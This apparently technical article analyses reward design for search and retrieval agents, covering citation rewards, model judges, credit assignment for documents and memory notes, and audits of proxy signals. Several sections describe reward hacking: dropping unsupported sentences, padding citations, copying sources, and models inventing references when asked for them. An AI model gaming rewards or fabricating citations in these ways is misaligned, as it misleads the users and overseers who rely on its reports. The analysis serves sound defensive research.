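A claim without a citation gets p(c) = 1. Its r(c) is 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it needs one. The two scores combine as

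f(c) = 2 · r(c) · p(c) / (r(c) + p(c)),

or 0 if both are 0. A claim with partial support and a relevant source scores 0.67. The whole report earns

citation reward = 0.6 · F + 0.4 · V,

where F is the average of f(c) over all claims and V is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent really retrieved. V is 0 if the report cites nothing.

In the four-sentence answer about restarts, the first two sentences score 1 and the other two score 0, so F is 0.5. Both sources are real, so V is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If the assistant deletes the last two sentences, the reward rises to 1. The answer then correctly explains what a watchdog timer does but offers no diagnosis or remedy.

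The other parts of DR Tulu's reward are there partly to prevent this, but each has a gap of its own:

| Term | What it rewards | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real identifiers (V) | Citing only what the search returned | Citing any retrieved snippet, relevant or not |
| Support, r(c) | Evidence for claims that need it | Leaving out difficult claims, or copying the source |
| Relevance, p(c) | Sources on the right topic | Adding spare citations, since the judge reads a claim's snippets together |
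| Search reward | Up to three searches | Three searches for anything |
| Format reward | An answer, a query and at least one citation, each correctly marked | A single token citation |
| Content criteria | Points that a good report should cover | Whatever the criteria omit or the judge misreads |

No term in the formulas measures whether the agent used the source, and a source's quality counts only if one of the content criteria mentions it. The formulas allow these gaps, but the agent may not have exploited all of them.

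### Criteria that change during training

The content criteria, or rubrics, do most of the work. For each question, a program first searches the web, and a language model uses the results to write a set of criteria that stays in force throughout training. The judge scores a report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the content score is

S = (sum of weight × score over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

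Fixed criteria can't anticipate everything an agent might try. So at each training step, Shao and colleagues had the agent write eight reports on the same question, then had a language model compare them and propose new criteria. Some criteria reward a strength that only the better reports have, and others penalise a fault, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, which the 2023 study suspected search engines of doing. In a small trial, the agent began putting Python code into a survey of research papers, and a new criterion against irrelevant code made this less common.

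To keep the list short, the program drops any new criterion on which all eight reports score the same, then keeps up to five that separate the reports most. This makes sense because training depends on differences between reports. But if all eight copy their sources equally, the program drops the rule against copying. The changing criteria helped moderately. Training without them lowered average benchmark scores by up to two points.

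The team switched off the citation reward after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving results and was slowing training considerably. A comparison up to step 1,300 seemed to justify the decision, with an average score of 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it. That short comparison alone would have been misleading, because citations got worse later in the main run and the team switched the reward back on at step 3,350.

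The final agent did well on a benchmark of scientific questions:

| System | Content score | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 81.4 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 91.6 | 47.3 | 37.6 |

Content and citations improved together, so the conflict the 2023 study found between useful answers and precise citations is not inevitable. The last three systems have almost the same content score but very different citation precision, so neither measure can replace the other. A model scored the content here, whereas people rated usefulness in 2023. The commercial systems also cite whole web pages instead of snippets, which may have lowered their citation scores.

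Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, reuse the same kinds of reward, weighted 0.5 for content, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for searching. An agent can earn 30% of the total by searching enough and formatting its report correctly. To make the content reward more reliable, they gather the evidence first and then derive both the question and its grading criteria from it. Their agent performed about as well as DR Tulu with roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

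### Invented sources

DR Tulu's V term deals with the first of the four questions, whether the source exists. This is easy to check when an agent may cite only what it has retrieved, but much harder when a model writes references from memory.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked whether training encourages models to invent references. He registered his predictions before running any model. He then gave twelve open models 900 questions on American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine, which they answered without searching. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third asked for something that doesn't exist. The models came from three series. Each series had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three later versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

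| Estimated share of answers with an invented citation | Neutral question | Question that asks for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Further-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers don't explain this difference. Among the further-trained models, a request for citations led to 28 points more fabrication than a request for an equally long answer that didn't mention sources.

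The base models mostly did not follow the request, rather than citing more carefully, and one of them cited something in only 5.3% of its answers. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference between base and further-trained models fell to 41.5 points. One new base model behaved like the further-trained ones: its rate rose from 48% to 72%.

The further-trained models cite more references, which explains part of the effect. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its references was invented, so each extra reference was another chance to fail.

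These rates are uncertain. The model judge that checked the references found 78% of the invented ones a person had identified, and 78% of the references it flagged as invented really were. Naboulsi supplied all the human labels himself. The judge also became harsher partway through the study. Under the checking procedure he had originally registered, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, at 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

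Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that looked at the number of citations, their format, and whether the authors and journals seemed plausible, but did not check whether the sources existed. It preferred the further-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of these pairs were tied. The scorer was rewarding the number of citations, and convincing detail added almost nothing. No company is known to have trained a model with this scorer, so the result shows only that such a reward would favour the behaviour.

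One of Naboulsi's main predictions failed. If models invent references because training rewards it, fabrication should increase most for obscure but real sources, where a model probably can't recall the reference and would have to say so to be honest. But fabrication rose about as much for well-known sources. The study had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing an effect of the expected size with twelve models, and a smaller chance with fifteen, where the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

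Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions may supply references because someone asked for them, even if training never rewarded fake ones. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models, which he did not do.

An operator can act on the result before settling its cause. A citation count should not be a success signal unless something also checks that the sources exist. The operator can do this by matching each citation to its collection. A reader still has to check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

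### How accurately models check citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as that reader. They produced a report on 25 subjects, from calculus to beekeeping, and deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of its claims. For each of 624 pairs of a claim and a source, the models judged whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. A panel of six models proposed the correct labels, and a person reviewed all 1,248.

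The results use F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as DR Tulu's f(c). F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 for relevance but only from 0.65 to 0.75 for support, where the differences between models were within the margin of error. Price didn't predict accuracy. The best judge of relevance, GPT-5-mini, was the third cheapest.

The judges rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest deliberate errors and nearly all of those with plain contradictions. When judging support, they more often erred by rejecting good citations, at rates from 18% to 47% depending on the model.

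False rejections matter more when most citations are sound, but only 18% of the pairs in this test had real support. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 citations, 900 of them good, and the judge rejects 30% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It rejects 270 good citations and 90 bad ones, so three-quarters of its rejections are wrong. An agent trained on those verdicts might learn to cite less or to hedge claims it could have supported.

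Leung and colleagues tested only one report, and two of the eight judges had also helped to propose the correct labels. Newer models may do better. Even so, an operator should measure both false positives and false negatives on its own documents, because two judges with the same F1 can lead an agent to behave differently.

### Pages written to be cited

Even a perfect check that sources support an answer could still accept a page written to attract citations. Publishers who once competed for high search rankings now try to get their pages into model-written answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* studies how to rewrite web pages for this purpose. It counts how often an answer cites the rewritten page. It also measures whether the answer improves and whether the citations support it, which a publisher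 who profits from being cited has less reason to check.

In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four added words could move a citation to a cartoon summary, which suggests that a publisher might gain citations by stating the likely answer in the words a model would use. They didn't test this on live search engines, where a page also has to appear in the model's search results before the model can cite it. Clear wording also helps readers, so an operator can't treat every such page as manipulation.

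The strict form of precision offers some protection, since a page that only repeats another cited source gets no credit. But the original source gets no credit either, because the copy would still support the claim if the original were removed.

The fourth question is whether the source is a good one. *Verified Misguidance* points to existing checklists that score a document's quality separately from its support for a claim. The cold-store company would need a similar checklist for its own manuals. If a product team opened its chapter with "nightly restarts mean the watchdog limit is too short", the assistant would have a real, relevant source that fully supported the wrong diagnosis.

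## Working out which retrieved documents deserve the credit

Crediting every passage the retriever supplied for a successful task can reward many passages that made no difference. A company might still do this because citations are unreliable, since an assistant can cite a passage it never used. Suppose an assistant completes 80 of 100 tasks with retrieval and 72 of the same tasks without it, and retrieval never turns a success into a failure. Then 72 of the 80 successes would have happened anyway. If the retriever supplies ten passages per task, and a single passage makes the difference in each of the other eight successes, only eight of the 800 credited passages deserve the credit.

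The assistant would have completed the other 792 tasks without retrieval, so a retriever trained on all 800 would mostly learn what passages look like on tasks that don't need them. Retrieval also causes some failures, so a net gain of eight might come from 15 extra successes and seven new failures. The company would then blame all ten passages for each new failure, although one misleading passage may have caused it.

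Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The company can estimate each document's utility in several ways, and the more accurate ones generally need more runs of the assistant.

### Testing documents alone or by removal

Crediting everything retrieved needs no extra runs. The eRAG method of Salemi and Zamani, which predicted a small model's results better than human labels did, gives the model one document at a time and scores each answer:

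score of *d* = E(M(q, {d}), y)

Here M(q, {d}) is the model's output for query *q* with document *d* alone, y is the expected output, and E is the task's own measure, such as whether the two match exactly. Scoring ten documents takes ten runs, but each run is short. The compute needed to run a language model can grow with the square of its input length, so many short inputs may take less compute than one long one. With 50 documents per question, eRAG was on average about 2.5 times as fast as running the model on the whole list.

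The eRAG score has no baseline. If the model can answer a question unaided, any document that doesn't mislead it gets the full score, so the 72 easy tasks cause the same problem as before. An operator can correct for this by running the model once with no documents and subtracting that result from each document's score.

Removal instead starts with the full list. The operator runs the assistant with every document, then once more for each document with that one left out. Ten documents need eleven runs, each using all or all but one of the documents. This measures what a document adds to the others, which is closer to how the assistant uses that document. But if two documents contain the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

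### Two documents that help only together

Suppose the cold-store company also has a design document, which mentions that the nightly job reads every log file on the controller. Explaining why the job takes longer each week requires both this document and the release note about undeleted logs. The table compares this pair with two copies of a document that explains the whole fault, using invented success rates.

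| | Complementary pair | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither document | 20% | 20% |
| Success with either one | 20% | 80% |
| Success with both | 80% | 80% |
| Credit for each, tested alone | 0 points | 60 points |
| Credit for each, by removal | 60 points | 0 points |
| Credit for each, averaged over both orders | 30 points | 30 points |

Testing each document on its own gives the complementary pair no credit, so a retriever trained on those scores would learn to leave both out. Removing one document at a time gives each of them 60 points, a total of 120 for a gain of only 60. Salemi and Zamani found that eRAG's scores predicted results less well as the list of retrieved documents grew longer. They attribute this to scoring each document separately when the model combines information from all of them.

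The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the documents one at a time in every possible order and averages the gain each one brings, so the credits sum to the total gain. For ten documents, this requires results for all 1,024 subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

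Even an exact Shapley value doesn't show whether the company can safely drop a document. All four documents in the table get 30 points, yet dropping one of the copies would lose nothing, while dropping one of the complementary pair would lose the whole gain. *UpliftMem* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by learning the value of whole sets of stored notes. However, an operator has direct results only for the sets an agent has used, and must run the agent again to test any other set.

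### Randomising what the reader sees

A random sample of subsets is cheaper than all 1,024. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, present a method called SCARLet that drops passages at random and measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer each time. It then chooses the credits α that minimise

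Σᵢ (zᵢ − α · vᵢ)² + λ‖α‖²,

where zᵢ is the measurement from run *i* and vᵢ records which passages were present (1) or absent (0), with an extra entry for the baseline. The λ term keeps a small number of runs from producing extreme credits. If SCARLet tried all four combinations of two documents equally often, with λ set to zero, it would give every document in the table above 30 points.

On three datasets with ten passages per question, ranking passages by these credits put the correct ones near the top, with an nDCG of at least about 0.8. When Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, training a retriever on the credits raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.0% on questions that require facts from several passages, but lowered it from 83.5% to 81.3% on one fact-checking dataset.

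SCARLet requires the correct answer in advance. A company without answer keys can instead randomly hide a passage in live use on some of the occasions when the retriever would have supplied it. Chance then decides whether the passage is shown, so it can't seem useful merely because it comes up on easy tasks. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a method by Behnam and Wang that randomises which stored notes an agent receives, with known probabilities. The method can also estimate the value of notes the original retriever would have missed.

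The drawback is that this method needs a lot of data. Suppose a passage raises success from 72% to 80%, the retriever picks it 1,000 times, and the company hides it 100 of those times. The estimated gain has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the company could easily miss the real 8-point gain. Hiding the passage half the time cuts the standard error to 2.7 points but deprives far more engineers of a useful passage. Few passages in a repair manual will be retrieved 1,000 times. The company could instead randomise a whole category, such as release notes, and measure its average value.

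### Learning from what an agent opens

Reruns take more compute with a search agent, because each run may include dozens of searches and removing one document can change every later query. Zhou and colleagues' method, LRAT, assigns credit from the agent's logs instead, as Cursor does for its code retriever. LRAT pairs each opened document with the query that led the agent to open it, and treats that query's unopened results as bad matches. Zhou and colleagues consider this safe because, when they shuffled the results, the agent opened documents fairly evenly across ranks, with little of the position bias found in human clicks.

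A model judge then reads what the agent wrote right after opening each document, and drops the document if it seems to have contributed nothing. In a check against labelled evidence, the judge kept 97.2% of the opened documents that contained evidence, but also 74.8% of those that didn't. Some of the documents without labelled evidence may have helped in ways the labels miss, for example by ruling out a candidate.

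LRAT also gives more weight to documents that the agent reasoned about at length. If the agent wrote *l* tokens of reasoning after opening a document, the weight is

w = (1/μ) · (1 − exp(−ln 2 · l/β)),

where β is the median length and μ is the average of the part in the second pair of brackets, so the weights average 1. That part is 0.5 for reasoning of median length, 0.75 for twice the median and about 0.94 for four times the median. A very long passage of reasoning therefore counts for less than twice as much as a typical one.

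The reason for using length is that the agent wrote more after opening documents that contained evidence, and more in runs that ended in a correct answer. But an agent might also write at length about a confusing document. Zhou and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured three agents' success rates on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. They also trained retrievers separately on runs with wrong and right answers:

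| Training data for the retriever | GPT-OSS | MiniMax-M2.1 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on agent runs | 9.0% | 38.2% | 43.9% |
| Opened documents | 11.5% | 39.0% | 53.2% |
| Opened documents that passed the judge | 11.8% | 44.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, weighted by length | 12.2% | 48.3% | 54.6% |
| 10,000 examples from wrong-answer runs | 10.7% | 43.6% | 50.6% |
| 10,000 examples from right-answer runs | 11.8% | 45.3% | 52.6% |

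The length weight raised MiniMax-M2.1's score by 3.5 points but changed the other two agents' scores by less than a point. GLM-4.7 lost 0.7 points, or about six questions, which could be chance. A team copying the method could reasonably start without the weight, then test whether adding it helps their agent.

The wrong-answer runs are more surprising. With GLM-4.7, they improved success by 6.7 points, more than three-quarters of the 8.7-point gain from the right-answer runs. An agent can search sensibly and open useful documents, then fail for some other reason. In this experiment, most of the information evidently came from the agent's choice of what to open and the judge's reading of its reasoning, and the final result added a little more.

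### Documents the agent opens later

LRAT's rule about unopened documents can mislabel good matches as bad ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, collected new runs from Tongyi Deep Research, the search agent that Zhou and colleagues used. Of the 67,934 pairs they kept as good matches, 18,138 (26.7%) involved a document that one search had returned but the agent opened only after a later search. LRAT's rule would have marked many of these documents as bad matches for the earlier query.

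Some of those labels could still be right, because a document may be useless for one query and useful for the next. The rate may also differ in ordinary use, because the search tool in these runs showed only new documents in its main results and listed repeats separately, which could affect when the agent opened them. Still, an agent may pass over a document without having rejected it.

Chen and colleagues therefore use three kinds of bad match, with different weights in training:

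- Documents the agent had already opened and found useful have a weight of 3, because they have nothing new to offer.
- Documents it had opened and found unhelpful have a weight of 1.
- Documents it never opened at any point in the run have a weight of 0.3, because nobody knows whether they would have helped.

Useful documents get the largest penalty because an agent gains little from reading the same document twice. In the runs Zhou and colleagues released, 54.9% of opened documents came back in a later search, often at the top. From the eighth search onwards, only 3.9 of the ten results were new on average. To help it avoid such repeats, the ITER retriever also receives the main question, the earlier queries and the agent's latest reasoning.

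With Tongyi Deep Research, ITER raised success on BrowseComp-Plus to 49.2%, compared with 43.7% for LRAT. Both scores are well above those Zhou and colleagues reported for this agent, so only comparisons within the same experiment mean much. When ITER received only the current query, as LRAT does, it reached 45.3%. Removing the penalty for documents already read lowered the full version's success to 43.5%, so the penalty appears to account for most of the advantage. Giving all three kinds of document the same weight lowered success to 45.3%, but this changed both the penalty for repeats and the discount for unopened documents, so it doesn't show how much the discount helped.

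The results are more modest on InfoSeek-Eval, the other benchmark, which is closer to the training data. ITER scored 78.7% and LRAT 72.0%, while plain BM25 scored 77.3% without any training. BM25 did much worse on BrowseComp-Plus, at 31.1%. A company should include BM25 in its comparison before adopting either method.

### Restarting a run from the middle

*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the final answer to judge individual passages by replaying part of the run. The method stops an agent after one of its queries, gives it a single candidate passage and lets it continue to a final answer. It repeats this from the same point for each of 20 candidates per query. An agent that makes five searches would need 100 continuations for one question, which takes far more computation than reading logs.

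Liu and colleagues give each passage a score of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A language model also rates, from 0 to 100, how well the passage answers the query at that step. They rank the passages by score and break ties by the relevance rating. The top passage counts as a good match only if it led to a correct answer and has a rating of at least 60. If no passage meets both conditions, they discard the query.

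The relevance rating is necessary because an agent can recover from a useless passage by searching again, and that passage then still gets a 1 for the final result. Removing the rating lowered average accuracy on seven question sets from 42.3% to 40.6%, while removing the final result lowered it to 41.1%. The rating therefore seems to matter at least as much as the final result, even though the final result requires extra runs. But the rating isn't entirely independent of the answer key, because the model that produces it is often given a likely answer to the query, inferred from the correct final answer.

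After two rounds of training the agent and the retriever in turn, average accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 41.8% for the best rival retriever. A third round brought no further gain. On two of the question sets, the agent also needed about 10% to 15% fewer searches than with that rival. SCARLet's retriever scored 40.7% in the same test, lower than the general-purpose retriever E5, which scored 41.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that usefulness measured for a single answer may not carry over to a search with many steps.

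Replaying an agent's run from the middle can credit a passage that completes something the agent found earlier. But it still tests the passages from each search one at a time, so it would miss the release note and the design document if the same query returned both and neither helped alone.

### Credit for each round of search

Training the agent instead of the retriever raises the same problem. With an outcome reward, reinforcement learning normally gives every search in a successful run equal credit, including searches that found nothing. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to redistribute that credit. A round of search earns credit only if it found new, relevant evidence and the agent's reasoning was correct. If two of five rounds in a successful run qualify, each gets 2.5 times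 the usual credit and the other three get none, so the total stays the same.

When a run fails, Wang and colleagues keep the blame equal across all rounds. They thought blaming particular rounds would be too unreliable, because a sensible search can fail when the collection lacks the answer or the retriever can't find it. This fits the LRAT result that failed runs contain many useful choices.

On 400 hard questions, tried four times each, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 29.9% to 31.4% and a smaller agent's from 21.0% to 22.3%, gains of about five or six questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that success depends on a few important rounds, but their judge denied credit to only 13.8% of the rounds in successful runs. That suggests most rounds contributed something, or that the judge was lenient. In a check on 97 rounds, the judge's decisions matched people's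 about 95% of the time.

### Notes that gain or lose value with each result

Some agents store notes from finished tasks and retrieve them for later ones. A common way to decide which notes to keep using is to give each a value Q and update it after every task that retrieves it:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the task's result, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets how fast the value changes. Because every retrieved note gets the same r, this is the cheapest form of credit assignment, with the added danger that a high value makes the agent retrieve the note more often.

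Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, show why more results don't correct the mistake. Let θ be the difference the note really makes and n the number of times the agent has retrieved it. The average squared error of the note's average result, taken as an estimate of θ, is

(v₀ + a)² + σ²/n.

Here v₀ is the success rate without the note, a is the bias from the kinds of task and the other notes it appears with, and σ² is the variance of the results. Only the last term shrinks as n grows. Suppose the assistant repairs 75% of all faults with or without a note, but retrieves the note mainly for easy faults, where it succeeds 95% of the time. Then θ is 0, v₀ is 0.75 and a is 0.20. The note's average result approaches 95%, and subtracting the 75% baseline still leaves 20 percentage points of undeserved credit.

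Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. When they made an agent try neglected notes more often, more notes received feedback but performance fell. They attribute the drop to weak notes gaining credit for successes they hadn't caused. Their own method keeps at most four notes per task, two from successes and two from failures. It averaged 0.753 across three benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best rival tested on all three, with a memory 84% smaller. The four-note limit reduces how many notes can gain false credit, but it doesn't make the credit given to the remaining notes more accurate.

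*Delivered, Not Used* measures how poorly task results reflect whether agents used individual notes. Xu and colleagues examined 8,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with three memory systems. A model judge followed each note through the run to see whether the agent acted on it and what happened next. Most notes were irrelevant to the task, and agents ignored 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those without memory.

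In 23.2% of the runs where a note helped, the agent still failed the task, so an update based on the result would have demoted a helpful note. In five of the 16 runs where a note did harm, the agent succeeded anyway, and the update would have promoted the harmful note. With only 16 such runs, the true share of successes could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%. The judge read records of the runs but didn't rerun the tasks, so it could tell that an agent followed a note but not what the agent would have done without it.

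A single score per note is also too crude when tasks differ. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measures how much adding a note changes the reward on a particular later task, with the surrounding text held fixed, and reports a profile across tasks instead of one score. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a related point about agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, where an action that worked before may no longer be possible.

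### How one false success spreads

Suppose the cold-store assistant saves a note after the first ticket closes, recommending a longer watchdog timer for nightly restarts. The note starts with a value of 0.5, and α is 0.1. Over the next seven weeks, seven similar tickets arrive, the assistant repeats the advice, and each ticket closes after a couple of quiet nights. The note's value rises to 0.76. When the first controller begins restarting again, the company records a failure, and the value drops only to 0.68. It would take four failures in a row to bring the value from 0.76 to below 0.5.

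By then the assistant may also have stored seven more notes, one from each later ticket. These all come from the same mistake, although they look like independent confirmation. Correcting the first note doesn't correct the others unless the company has recorded which notes the assistant was using when it wrote each one.

Experiments have found parts of this process in real agents. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested AgentDriver, an agent that plans a vehicle's path, with memories of its own imperfect plans and with memories of the correct paths. The agent performed worse with its own plans from early on, whatever rule decided which runs to store. The paper's explanation is that the agent imitates an error it retrieves, and storing the new run makes the error available to later tasks.

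*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects a later action from one that the agent copies into a new note, where it can remain after the original is gone. It proposes keeping the records of past runs, but writing a summary for each task only when needed and discarding it afterwards. This prevents errors from persisting in the summaries, though an error in the records can still affect later actions.

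Deleting a bad note may not be enough either. *StateWise* (2026) gave agents a correct record, a corrupted one or none, keeping everything else the same. One corrupted record made agents complete fewer tasks and take unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but did little to restore task completion, because the agents still lacked the information in the correct record. If the cold-store company only deletes the advice about the timer, its assistant will still have no information about the undeleted logs.

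## Checking a signal before relying on it

The cold-store assistant's bad note gained value because the company treated closed tickets as proof of repair. Before using a signal to choose or train a retriever, an operator can compare it with the true outcome on an audit sample. The comparison should show how often the signal is wrong and whether it is equally wrong for each version the operator is considering.

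### Drawing an audit sample

For the cold-store company, the procedure could be:

1. Write down what counts as a lasting repair, such as the earlier 60-day definition, before looking at any results.
2. Draw tickets at random from the closed ones and, separately, from those still open.
3. Ring the customers, without telling the caller which version of the assistant handled the ticket or whether the engineer closed it.
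4. Count false successes (closed tickets without a lasting repair) and false failures (open tickets with one) for each type of fault and each group of engineers.
5. Do this for at least two versions, and check whether the one with the higher closing rate also produces more lasting repairs.

Suppose engineers closed 80% of tickets. The company audits 200 of these and finds 160 lasting repairs, then audits 100 open tickets and finds 30. The estimated repair rate is 0.8 × 160/200 + 0.2 × 30/100 = 70%. Auditing only closed tickets would have missed the repaired faults whose tickets stayed open, an estimated 6% of all tickets.

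The average can hide large differences between groups. The 20% rate of false successes might come from a rate of 5% for sensor faults, which make up two-thirds of closed tickets, and 50% for intermittent restarts. If a new retriever leads engineers to close more restart tickets, the overall rate rises even though neither group's rate has changed. To estimate each group's rate, the company may have to audit extra cases of the rarer faults, then weight them back to their normal share when calculating the overall rate.

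Some customers won't answer. If the company can't reach 40 of 200 customers, and 128 of the other 160 report a lasting repair, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate for all 200 could be from 64% to 84%. It is better to keep trying those 40 than to replace them with customers who are easier to reach, because the two groups may differ.

### How many cases to audit

To compare two versions with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of audited cases per version is

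n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Telling 90% from 80% takes

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196 cases per version.

Telling 90% from 88% takes about 3,830 cases per version. At fifteen minutes a case, auditing both versions would take about 1,900 hours, compared with about 100 hours for 200 cases per version. The smaller audit can't reliably detect a two-point difference, so a team that runs it and finds no significant difference can't conclude that the versions are equally good. The sample-size formula also assumes independent cases, so 200 tickets from five customers would provide less information than 200 tickets from 200 customers.

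### Right within each version, wrong between them

Even if closed tickets go with real repairs in every version, the closing rate can favour the wrong version. The table gives invented results for 1,000 tickets each:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 600 | 750 |
| Closed and repaired | 540 | 600 |
| Open but repaired | 160 | 50 |
| All repairs | 700 | 650 |
| Correlation between closing and repair | 0.53 | 0.54 |

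Version B closes 150 more tickets but repairs 50 fewer faults. The correlation between closure and repair within each version could arise because easy faults are more likely to be both closed and repaired. It doesn't show what changed between the versions, such as a new reminder that encourages engineers to close tickets sooner.

Auditing about 200 closed tickets per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share of real repairs from 90% to 80%. Confirming that B repairs fewer faults overall would take about 1,370 tickets per version. The smaller audit shows that a closed ticket is weaker evidence of a repair under B, so the company can't compare the two closing rates directly, but it doesn't prove that B is worse.

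A signal can also be poor on single cases but rank systems well, as model judges of relevance did. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted. Every judge agreed poorly with the individual votes, with a Cohen's κ of 0.05 to 0.30. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. Two larger Claude models reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna only 0.17. Unlike random disagreements, a consistent preference for one chatbot doesn't cancel out in a ranking. The votes record what users liked, so a judge that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right.

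Without human votes, a team might check one judge against another from a different company. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of chatbots for which the voters had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so combining them didn't improve accuracy. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree produced eight conclusions, seven of them correct, and left the other 15 pairs undecided. A team that saw only how often the judges agreed couldn't tell which of these two cases it had.

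Collecting more verdicts from a judge doesn't remove its bias. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna did not reliably identify the voters' favourite on 16 of the 23 pairs.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial would take too long to show who survives. They measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. It warns that such trials are often smaller and shorter, so they can miss harms.

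The statistician Ross Prentice set out a formal standard in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice's main condition is that once researchers know the surrogate, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. For the cold-store company, this would mean

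P(repaired | closed, version) = P(repaired | closed),

and the same for open tickets. The closing rate in the example fails, because 90% of closed tickets are real repairs under A and only 80% under B. The audit of 200 closed tickets per version is therefore a partial test of Prentice's condition.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a small audit can miss a real difference. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criteria without having a causal link to the outcome, because something else may affect both.

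Later methods pool many trials and measure separately whether patients with a better surrogate do better, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Weir and Taylor quote British guidance that relying only on the first, patient-level relationship "is not sufficient". A comparison between two retrievers corresponds to a trial, so a company needs several comparisons in which it measured both the signal and the true outcome. It could then estimate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the signal that would justify expecting any change in the outcome. The company might learn, for example, to ignore a rise of less than four points in the closing rate.

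### The surrogate index

Economists often combine several early signals into a surrogate index. Using past cases, they fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from early signals S and background characteristics X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

In a new test, they compute this prediction for every case and compare the two versions' averages. The cold-store company could predict 60-day repairs from whether the ticket closed, whether the controller restarted within two weeks, and the type of fault.

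*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

- Assignment to the two versions is random, or any differences between the groups are fully accounted for by X.
- Once S and X are known, the version gives no further information about Y. This is Prentice's condition applied to several signals at once.
- The relationship between early signals and the outcome is the same in the past data and the new test.

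The second assumption can fail even if the version affects the outcome only through the early signals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it fails when an unrecorded factor affects both the signals and the outcome. A change might then raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

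Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tried a simple index on 1,098 test groups at Netflix. The index used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its daily average over 63 days. Conclusions based on the index agreed with the full 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the changes that passed at 63 days. None of the changes it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

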